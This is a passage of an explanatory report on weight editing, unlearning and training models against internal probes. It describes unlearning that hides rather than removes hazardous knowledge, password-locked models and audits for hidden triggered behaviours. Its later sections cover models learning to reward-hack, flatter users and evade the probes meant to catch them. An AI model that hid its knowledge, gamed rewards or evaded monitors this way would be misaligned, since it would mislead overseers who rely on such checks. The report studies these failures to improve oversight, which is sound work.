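Unlike steering, a change to the weights stays in every copy of the model, including copies that people download and run themselves. If the change only makes a failure harder to see, the failure will be harder to see in every copy. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that further training rarely alters what a model can do, and usually adds a thin "wrapper" that makes its abilities look changed.

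### Rewriting a single fact

ROME, the 2022 editing method, relies on the idea that any matrix can act as a memory that stores values under keys, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains. In an MLP, the key is the list of neuron activations that the last matrix, W, receives. The value is the vector W returns, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. When a model processes "the Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark and the value carries facts about it, such as its city.

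Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key, k\*. ROME places the landmark's name after many random openings and averages the activations that reach W, so that the edit doesn't depend on one phrasing.
2. Find the new value, v\*. Gradient descent searches for an output of W that makes the model answer "Paris". As *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes, the search also uses prompts whose answers should stay the same.
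3. Find the smallest change to W that returns v\* for k\*.

The smallest change is the one that disturbs the outputs for other keys least. ROME estimates those other keys from ordinary text and summarises them in a matrix C, the average of each key multiplied by its own transpose. Minimising the average squared disturbance gives:

new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) × s

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ ÷ (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The first bracket is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The row s determines how much of that gap each key receives. For k\*, the Space Needle's key, s × k\* is always 1, so it receives the whole change. The gap is a column and s is a row, so their product is a matrix of rank one, which gave the method its full name, Rank-One Model Editing.

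Suppose that keys have two entries and a value is a single number. In ordinary text, the first entry has an average square of 4 because it responds to landmarks in general. The second rarely responds to anything and has an average square of 0.25, and the average product of the two is zero. The Space Needle's key is (2, 1), its value is 3 and the engineer wants 8. C⁻¹k\* is (0.5, 4), and dividing it by its dot product with the key, which is 5, gives s = (0.1, 0.8). ROME multiplies s by the gap between 3 and 8 and adds the result, (0.5, 4), to the weights. The Space Needle's value rises by 0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 5, to 8. The value for another landmark with the key (2, 0) rises by 1, but it would have risen by 4 if the engineer had ignored C.

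*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) presents ROME as a tool for understanding how models store facts and lists its limits as a way to correct them. ROME edits one fact at a time, in only one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for a Seattle landmark, because the model stores the two statements separately. Even after a successful edit, the model will also generate plausible new facts that are probably false. Later methods edit many facts at once, but developers who worry about misuse usually want to remove a model's knowledge of a whole subject.

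### Unlearning by further training

The simplest form of unlearning reverses ordinary training. Training normally lowers a model's error on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the material the model should forget. Developers usually combine the two:

loss = error on text to keep − β × error on text to forget

The number β sets how strongly training pushes towards forgetting. Without the first term, training could raise the second error by ruining the model's ability to write anything. *Seamless Deception* (2026) also describes rejection tuning, which trains a model to decline questions about a subject, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour one answer in a pair over the other.

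These methods train a model to change what it writes, which it can do without losing the knowledge. Researchers have used the same algorithms to hide knowledge on purpose by adding a copy of each question, with a secret password in front, to the material the model should retain. The trained model seems ignorant of the subject until someone supplies the password, so testers who don't have it can't tell whether the knowledge was removed or hidden.

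Another group of methods disrupts a model's internal representations. In circuit breaking, as O'Brien and colleagues explain it, developers train small add-on matrices at several layers with a two-part objective:

loss = change in activations on harmless text + overlap between old and new activations on hazardous text

The first part of the objective keeps ordinary behaviour stable. The second part is lowest when the new activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the old ones, which should scramble whatever the model was computing. This intervenes deeper in the network than training on answers does. But a model could satisfy the objective by learning to detect the hazardous subject and disrupt its own processing, leaving the weights that store the knowledge largely unchanged.

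*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to argue that editing weights can hide information without removing it. It divides a model into a backbone, which computes the hidden activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Changing the decoder can leave very little information about a secret in the output. The paper also derives a minimum for the information left in the hidden activations, and that minimum depends only on the backbone. For example, if training changes only the last layer, earlier activations stay the same, and any probe that could read the secret from them still can. Most unlearning methods change more than the last layer, so how much information they leave behind has to be measured.

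### Four tests of a repair

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) lists three standard measures of an edit: reliability (the model gives the new answer), generalisation (it still gives that answer when the question is rephrased) and locality (other facts stay as they were). A developer who wants to remove something also needs to know whether the model's related knowledge is consistent with the change and whether the removed content comes back.

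Rewording the questions is the easiest way to test a repair, and many repairs fail. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describe a controlled Microsoft Research study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten specific information, but changing the questions showed that they had not. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), the models revealed supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. That is the highest rate, not a typical one, but a developer who relied on the standard tests would have missed the problem.

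Unlearning may hide information without removing it because the training suppresses the form of an answer. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearning mostly suppressed the sentence patterns that models use to answer and left the important word in the answer, such as an author's name, largely intact.

Translating a question is another way to reword it. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated a benchmark of facts about fictional authors into five languages. Unlearning a fact in one language often had little effect in another, and it carried over best between languages of the same family and script. Unlearning mostly changed the late layers, where the model turns concepts into a particular language, and left alone the concepts shared across languages in the early layers.

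An edit may remove knowledge more reliably if it is made in the right place. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that changes to late layers failed to erase knowledge, while changes to very early ones ruined the model's command of other languages. Its method targets the layers that represent concepts in the same way across languages. Training on three languages erased knowledge in up to 12, and an analysis of the models' internals indicated that the knowledge was removed rather than suppressed. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that edits last longer when they are made where a model retrieves a fact.

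Consistency is harder to test because facts depend on one another. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. This dependence also makes facts hard to remove, since a model can work out a missing fact from those that remain. For example, a model that forgets that Maria is Tom's grandmother can still infer it from knowing that Maria is Ruth's mother and Ruth is Tom's mother. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) maps such routes as a network of linked facts and looks for the minimum cut, the least damaging set of links to remove that breaks every route to the target. Forgetting either fact about Ruth would break the route in this example. The method removes facts more thoroughly than methods that treat each fact alone, but it has to sacrifice some true and harmless knowledge.

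Engineers have to test unrelated abilities across the whole series of edits. *Rebuilding ROME* addresses models that collapse when engineers make one edit after another. Small disturbances, like the shift of 1 in the other landmark's value, can also accumulate even if each edit passes its own test.

The last test of whether an edit removed knowledge or hid it is further training. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. No method could survive unlimited retraining, because anyone with enough text and computing power can teach a model a subject from scratch. The edited model should therefore be compared with one that never learned the subject. If the edited model learns it much faster, it probably still had most of the knowledge.

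*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes three levels of unlearning. Behavioural suppression holds only against people who send the model ordinary requests. At the next level, training has weakened the knowledge but not entirely removed it. True forgetting, which the survey calls an open challenge, would hold even against someone with full access to the weights.

### Neurons in models that seemed to forget

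The most direct evidence on whether editing hides a failure comes from a study that Anthropic published in November 2026. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses individual MLP neurons to examine models that had gone through unlearning. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it resembles a steering vector that the model itself turns on in certain contexts.

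Researchers had mostly stopped trying to interpret individual neurons because the same neuron often fires on unrelated texts. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are easier to interpret than people had thought.

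It also suggests why facts are hard to remove. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese press account of the study. When they disrupted the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Borges instead of García Márquez. The ROME paper had warned of such plausible falsehoods four years earlier. An overseer who sees the wrong name learns that the original answer is gone, but a user who doesn't know the right name may believe the wrong one.

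Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for practical tasks. They based the choice on the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, automated descriptions of when it fired, and the words that the Jacobian lens gave for its output. The neurons needed no labelled examples or further training. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

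Like SAEs, neurons are therefore most useful when nobody knows what to label, as in an audit for hidden behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Shone and Dunlap tested this on 68 small add-ons to models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools, without being told how the add-on had been trained.

| What the auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
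|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and the directions that training had changed most | 61% |
| The above, and readings of neurons | 75% |

One model discussed Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. But the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

These are good results for tools that need no training, but the success rates come only from models that had something to find, so they don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model with nothing to find. Opus 5.5 also judged its own audits against notes on each model's training, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't have.

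The part of the study most relevant to weight changes used publicly available models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some of the models scored close to 25% on the standard test of 1,987 four-choice questions. That is the rate for guessing, and it would usually count as successful removal.

That score depends on which letter the model chooses. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the answers. ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before. A model that had lost the knowledge should do this on about a quarter of those questions.

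This overstates what the models kept if some right answers are more plausible than the wrong ones, since a model could then rank them first without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues had to allow for similar shortcuts in a biology test. But Shone and Dunlap also compared the models' neurons before and after unlearning, and their findings explain the low scores without assuming that any knowledge was lost. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the rest of the computation. Others seem to compute the answer as usual until late layers suppress it. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to "hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

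The methods that worked by disruption scored best, because an exam made entirely of cybersecurity questions triggers the disruption every time. A developer who chose a method by its exam score would therefore tend to choose one that hides knowledge.

An earlier experiment pointed to the same conclusion without looking inside the models. In 2024, Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first. 凤凰网 reports that accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining returned to 88% of its original level. The models can't have learned those facts from the retraining, so most of them must have remained in the models.

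### Keeping knowledge out, or keeping it separate

Better evidence for lasting removal comes from methods that begin before or during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that excluded text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They checked every document against a list of keywords. In one version of their filter, a small classifier then reviewed documents containing at least two keywords, and the screening used less than 1% of the training computation. The strictest version removed about 8% of documents. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best post-training methods could withstand, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

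The filtered models could still use hazardous information if somebody put it in the prompt. This is an improvement for oversight, because a monitor can read a prompt. When a commenter asked about this weakness in a related method, its developers gave the same answer for companies that control access to their models. Monitoring doesn't help with models that people download, since nobody checks the prompts.

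Filtering also depends on accurate labels for the text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that one classifier for hazardous biology found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A looser filter would remove less harmless text but let more hazardous text through.

Shilov and colleagues instead let the model learn the subject in a part of the network that developers can delete. The idea comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), which controlled the weights each training example could change. Shilov and colleagues reserve some neurons and attention heads in every layer for the unwanted subject. Text on that subject can update only the reserved weights. When training on text known to be harmless, the developers set the reserved weights to zero so that the model learns to work without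 them. Unlabelled text can update all the weights. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The test used a small model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. It measured how much biology text it then took to bring the model back to the level of one trained on everything.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, which disrupts representations after training | 13 million |
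| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million |

The model with deleted weights relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never read the articles, while the one treated with RMU needed only a seventh as much text. With the weight-deletion method, learning general knowledge took about 6% longer. The method also handled mislabelled text better than filtering did, because the reserved weights were already good at biology and absorbed most of what the unlabelled articles taught.

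Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a larger version, called GRAM, which adds a removable module to every layer for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible models, so a vetted laboratory could use a model with the virology module while the public uses one without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, found that deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When they tried an unlearning method on an ordinary model, a little retraining brought nearly all the knowledge back.

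*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) compares a similar design with a model retrained without the unwanted text, the Harry Potter books. With the removable part switched off, the two models had the same error on the books. Comparison with a retrained model is the right standard for removal, but few developers can afford to retrain a leading model just for this test.

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its public models and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what they can do. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. And developers have to choose the subjects before training, so these methods can't repair a failure found afterwards. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to relax this last limit in mixture-of-experts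 models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. The method uses further training to move hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove.

The strongest evidence for lasting removal concerns knowledge with a recognisable source, such as virology, where a developer can list the documents that teach it. This evidence may not extend to the motives and habits that overseers also want to correct, such as flattery and deception, because no comparable set of documents teaches a chatbot to give way when a user objects.

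### What an edit does to the record

Changing the weights can make earlier findings out of date, so an audit record must identify the exact version of the model. A rank-one edit is easy to document because two lists of numbers and the layer they apply to are enough to reproduce it. Subtracting the product of the two lists restores the old weights, apart from rounding. Unlearning can change weights throughout the network, so the only complete record is a copy of the model from before the change.

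In Shone and Dunlap's audits, the auditor compared a model with its earlier version to find both the directions that training had changed and the changes in individual neurons. Without the earlier version, the auditor would have had only the outputs, which revealed 40% of the hidden behaviours. Investigators of an incident also need the weights that were running at the time, so a developer who has overwritten them can't do this forensic work, which Lindsey expects to become more common. But a saved copy of the old weights still contains whatever the edit was meant to remove, so somebody has to guard it.

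A visible failure leaves evidence even when no one is looking for it. If a chatbot openly answers dangerous questions, users report it, reviewers find the answers in transcripts, and the operator can count them before and after a correction. Refusals are also visible in the transcripts. But if unlearning has only hidden the knowledge, the model seems not to know the subject, both in the transcripts and on the developer's tests.

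The developer may then rely on the score and stop monitoring for the subject, or publish the weights. Shilov and colleagues note that even harmless further training on unrelated tasks can bring back suppressed information, so the knowledge could later return by accident. Investigators would start from a record that the model had forgotten the subject, and would probably look for the cause in the new training data.

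Hiding an answer can still protect people, as a refusal does, provided the developer records it as a block. The monitor then stays on, and somebody repeats the tests each time the model is trained further.

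## Whether training on internal signals ruins them as a check

If developers train a model against a probe, the probe's alarms will usually stop, whether the failure has gone or has only become harder to see. Since 2025, several groups have tested which of these happens. Their experiments bear on three separate questions:

- Did the model's behaviour improve?
- Does the probe used in training still work?
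- Do reading methods that played no part in the training still work?

When a model is trained on a probe's output, its behaviour can improve even as the probe becomes less accurate. The original probe can also fail while a newly fitted one works well.

### How a reading gets into training

| Use of internals | What developers do | Do gradients pass through a probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Add the probe's score to the error that training reduces | Yes |
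| Reward or penalty | Use the score to favour or disfavour a finished attempt | No |
| Preference label | Let the probe choose the better of two answers, then train the model to prefer it | No |
| Screening | Drop the attempts that the probe flags | No |
| Preventative steering | Add a vector for an unwanted trait during training and remove it afterwards | No probe involved |
| Concept ablation | Remove a concept from the activations during training and restore it afterwards | No probe involved |

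*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a milder version of the penalty. In reinforcement learning, each attempt has an advantage, which measures how its reward compares with those of other attempts. The method uses the model's activations to score each attempt for shortcut-taking, then shrinks the advantage of attempts with high scores. The model therefore learns less from a successful cheat, even though the cheat still earns its reward.

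### Gradients through a probe and rewards from its score

A linear probe scores an activation h as z = w · h + b. If developers add z to the loss, training has to work out how a small change in each entry of h would change z. The answer is the probe's own list of weights:

gradient of z with respect to h = w

Backpropagation then adjusts the earlier layers so that h moves opposite to w. In the two-number example from the start of the report, where w was (1, 0), this would lower the first entry of h and leave the second unchanged, even if the flattery depended only on the second.

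A reward affects the weights through the text instead. The model writes several answers, and each one contributes:

update = advantage × gradient of log(probability of the answer)

Here w doesn't appear in the gradient, so training isn't directly told where to move the activations. Suppose two answers each earn 1 point for the task, and the probe's penalty is 0.8 for the one that flatters the user and 0.1 for the other. The rewards are then 0.2 and 0.9, and subtracting their average of 0.55 gives advantages of −0.35 and +0.35. Training therefore makes the flattering answer less likely and the other more likely.

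This is why some people expect rewards to be safer than gradients through a probe, but rewards don't guarantee safety. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that models learned to avoid detection in some set-ups, even when the probe supplied only a penalty.

Developers can also run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the answer written by the model in training, and the probe reads the copy's activations. The reward depends only on the text, so training doesn't reward the model for changing how it represents a concept, though it could still reward text that misleads the copy. This is close to ordinary practice, because a conventional reward model is a separate language model with a simple scoring layer on its final activations.

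### Frozen and updated probes

The most direct test of training a model with gradients through a probe comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026). The paper tests whether a probe can make a model safer without any examples of good answers. For harmfulness, the researchers used Mistral 7B, which had no training to refuse requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B. All three models are small by current standards.

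The harmfulness experiments went as follows:

1. The researchers fitted a probe to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset.
2. The model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe scored every token of its answers.
3. Training updated the model, using gradients through the probe.
4. The researchers either left the probe frozen or updated it. To update it, they continued fitting it to the same labelled answers, using the changed model's activations.

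They repeated the last three steps up to 50 times. The training loss had two parts:

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL

The first part is a hinge loss. A positive score z means that the probe detects harm, and a token stops contributing to the loss once its score falls to −1. Tokens with scores of 2, −0.5 and −3 would contribute 3, 0.5 and 0, so the loss doesn't penalize tokens that the probe already rates as clearly safe. When the researchers used several probes, they added up the penalties.

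The second part, the KL anchor, discourages the model from changing its answers to harmless requests. At each position, it compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the next token:

KL = sum over possible tokens of p(original) × log(p(original) ÷ p(trained))

If the original model gives two words a probability of 50% each, a shift to 60% and 40% receives a penalty of 0.02, while a shift to 90% and 10% receives a penalty of 0.51. The researchers multiplied this penalty by a β of 4 or 16. Small adjustments therefore added little penalty, but the model could not easily lower its probe score by becoming worse at everything.

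When the probes were frozen, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. The table gives results on 40 prompts that were not used in training or in choosing which version of each model to test. Harmfulness scores run from 0, for an answer that gives no usable help with the request, to 1, the worst score. The last two columns show how well a new linear probe, fitted after training, could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

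| Probes used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | AUROC of new probe, Mistral | AUROC of new probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

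Developers who relied on the frozen probe would have concluded that they had fixed their models, when the models were still mostly unsafe. Updating the probe made a very large difference to behaviour, but the new probe worked about as well on the models that had improved as on those that hadn't. A good AUROC after training therefore shows that people can still detect the concept, but not that the training achieved its purpose.

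The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that checks what a model believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. One prompt is a request for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen3-14B wrote the article and made up whistleblowers, while a version trained against updated probes objected that the animal was real. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear probes. Scores on general tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions stayed about the same.

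These honesty gains are probably a little too high. The researchers tested up to 30 versions of each model on the same 100 MASK prompts and reported the most honest version that kept at least 95% of its general ability. A score from 100 prompts can easily be off by five points, so choosing the highest score favours lucky results. The harmfulness figures don't have this problem, because the researchers chose the versions using one set of prompts and tested them on another.

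### What the surviving probes could detect

New linear probes could also distinguish honest from dishonest answers after the honesty training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model. However, this was a fairly easy test, because the test examples came from the same dataset as the probes' training examples and the figures are for the best-performing layer.

The researchers also tested the new probes on other data. The probes scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on most of it, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on MASK. The original model's score on MASK was 0.73, so training was not the main cause of the low scores. But the researchers had measured the improvement in honesty on MASK, so a developer could not have relied on these probes to confirm it.

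The main test also used labelled answers from existing datasets, not answers the trained models wrote. It shows that a model still represents harm or dishonesty clearly when it reads text it did not write. A model might represent its own lies differently, and those matter more to an overseer.

A probe can detect a concept without detecting bad behaviour. For example, when a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model took "bomb" to mean an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe. A new probe still gave its highest score to the word "bomb". This shows, as the researchers say, that the concept remains detectable, but a monitor that raised an alarm at that word would have flagged a recipe.

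### Safer answers without refusals

The recipe was typical in that the models trained against harmfulness probes almost never refused. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful prompts. Instead, the models reinterpreted the request, wrote something that looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, or broke down into repetitive text, which was especially common with Mistral.

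This follows from the objective. The probe penalised harmful content but gave no signal about what a good answer would contain, and the KL anchor covered only harmless requests. A clear refusal is better for the user than a page of repeated numbers, and better for oversight because a reviewer can tell that the model recognised the request and declined it. With the honesty training, by contrast, answers stayed coherent and relevant.

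The improvement in safety was also fragile. The researchers then trained the Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content. The harmfulness score of the model trained against 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. (A newer judging model scored this test, so the starting figure differs slightly from the one in the table.) The score of the standard Llama 3 8B, with its usual refusals intact, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

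The trained models did resist a common technique for removing refusals, but they had few refusals to remove. The technique raised the standard Llama's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76 and changed theirs by at most 0.07. Their response to ordinary further training suggests that the method suppressed the harmful behaviour without removing it, much like the unlearning methods that hide knowledge.

### Nanda's worry about updating

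Nanda had expected that training against frozen probes would leave a model readable to new probes, and that updating the probes during training would work better but put that readability at risk. The September results support most of this. Training against frozen probes did not change behaviour much, and new probes worked on the resulting models. Updating the probes made the training far more effective, but the researchers did not find the damage he feared. The one hint of it came from another version of the experiment, in which some later layers became harder to read when the researchers discarded the probe after every update and fitted a new one from scratch.

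Fifty updates are too few to settle the matter. Nanda worried that pressure would accumulate, and a leading developer's training run applies far more of it. The KL anchor may also have helped keep the activations readable by limiting how much the models changed. The experiment is good evidence that training against a probe need not destroy probes as a kind of tool, but much weaker evidence that a developer could do this throughout the training of a large model.

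### Toxicity and preference labels

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared training on gradients through a probe with training on preference labels. They used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model without safety training, and asked it to reply to toxic comments from the internet.

For the preference method, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. The probe chose the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation then minimised:

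loss = −log σ(0.1 × (change in log probability of preferred reply − change in log probability of rejected reply))

Here σ is the logistic function, and the changes are relative to the original model. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely compared with the rejected one. As a baseline, Wehner and Fritz repeated the training with labels from a classifier that read only the text.

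In the other experiment, they trained the model to imitate toxic comments, as might happen with unfiltered data from social media. They added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, to see whether the model could learn from the data without becoming as toxic. Before any training, 22% or 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of training probe | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
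|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | Not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, with one or ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |

Training on the probe's preferences reduced toxicity and left the probe accurate. Putting the probe in the loss hardly reduced toxicity and made the probe slightly less accurate, though new probes worked as well as before. Wehner and Fritz suggest that gradients let the model evade the probe directly, whereas preference training encourages it to keep the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text. A simpler explanation may also be that the probe labelled all the replies before training began. It never scored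 the changed model, so evading it could not lead to better labels.

Most surprisingly, probes did worst after the training that never used one. This fits the earlier warning that developers can damage a check without training on it. But the model in that experiment also produced the fewest toxic replies, which left fewer examples for fitting and testing a new probe. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. The results are little more than a reason to test preference labels on larger models.

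### Rewards from a frozen copy

Goodfire tested the frozen-copy method on hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct its own long answers. One probe found factual claims in an answer, and another estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model could keep, retract or correct it. Separate probes on the frozen original model then scored the retraction or correction, and that model also judged whether the text was readable and on topic. The reward was the product of these scores, so a reply that scored well on the probes but made no sense received little reward.

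The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 30%. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading the model's internal signals as it wrote, which doesn't require training on them.

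The 10-point improvement seems real. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, the same as before, so it had not just learned to make fewer claims. Using the probes cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that checking the same claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000.

The reward probes also still worked after training. When the researchers used them to choose the best of 32 corrections, the probes did about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen model's. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, but they acknowledge that further training might change this. In its essay on intentional design, Goodfire reports that the approach kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, though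 the company accepts that simply backpropagating through a probe teaches a model to fool it.

A frozen copy is well suited to detecting hallucinations, because the original model already has much of the knowledge needed to flag a false claim. It is less promising for detecting motives, because the copy won't share a motive that the new model acquires during training, and can represent that motive only if the text reveals it. Running a probe on a frozen copy protects the probe from one kind of evasion, but the probe no longer reads the internals of the model that developers are trying to understand.

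### Rewards from the model in training

Wong and colleagues kept that access by running their probes on the model as it trained. They trained Qwen3-4B on tasks where it learned to cheat without being prompted to. When they simply penalised whatever the probe flagged, most runs on their coding task still ended in reward hacking.

They tested whether training had changed the probe's readings by giving the same text to the original and trained models and comparing the probe's scores. This separates a change in what the model writes from a change in how it represents the same words. In one experiment, they fitted a probe to examples of the cheat from three earlier training runs. This probe also suppressed the cheating in new runs, but its readings fell by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have considered these runs successful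 and might have kept trusting a damaged probe.

Screening preserved the probe better. When the researchers dropped flagged attempts instead of penalising them, the probe's readings did not drift. Some cheating continued because the probe missed some of it from the start, and those attempts still earned full reward.

The probe's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be. The researchers simulated monitors that made random mistakes, and those that were 70% or 90% accurate did at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn, unlike a real monitor's mistakes. With the 90% monitor, an attempt to cheat earned about 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 earned by an attempt to solve the problem.

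The researchers then applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An ordinary probe penalty did not reduce this flattery. With a more sensitive probe, easier questions and screening, flattery fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward, and medical performance fell by only 1.2 points. The same changes helped much less on a task about writing biographies, where the probe caught only about 30% of the false claims that emerged during training.

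### Adding or removing a concept during training

Preventative steering and concept ablation don't train the model to satisfy a probe, so they put less pressure on it to evade one. Preventative steering often uses a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait such as malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to learn the trait to fit the data.

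The strength of the vector added during training matters. Suppose that training on a set of harmful medical advice would push a malice entry from 0 to 3. If developers add 3 to that entry throughout training, the model fits the data without learning to raise the entry itself, so the entry returns to 0 when they remove the vector. If they add only 2, the model learns the remaining 1. If they add 5, it learns −2.

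A model trained on subtly bad answers in one subject, such as insecure code or poor legal advice, may start to behave badly in general. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested preventative steering against this problem in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. On four such datasets, steering cut the general misbehaviour of a 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 96.6%. After training on bad medical advice, for example, 19.75% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned without steering and 0.17% with it.

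The method did much worse in reinforcement learning. A smaller model learning to solve maths problems improved from 66% to 91% without steering. With a weak malice vector it stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This is probably because in supervised training the model imitates somebody else's text, but in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts, which the vector disrupts. With inoculation prompting, which makes a similar change through the prompt, the model still reached 91%.

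A simpler method also worked as well as the steering. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in ordinary examples, about 5% of the training data, to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than misaligned models did. This cut general misbehaviour by 94.3%, and the model still learned its task. The method didn't use the model's activations, so it put no direct pressure on internal signals an overseer might want to read. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that developers don't commonly use preventative steering in production. It also warns that common defences can leave bad behaviour that appears only in particular contexts, so a low average rate of misbehaviour doesn't show that a defence has worked.

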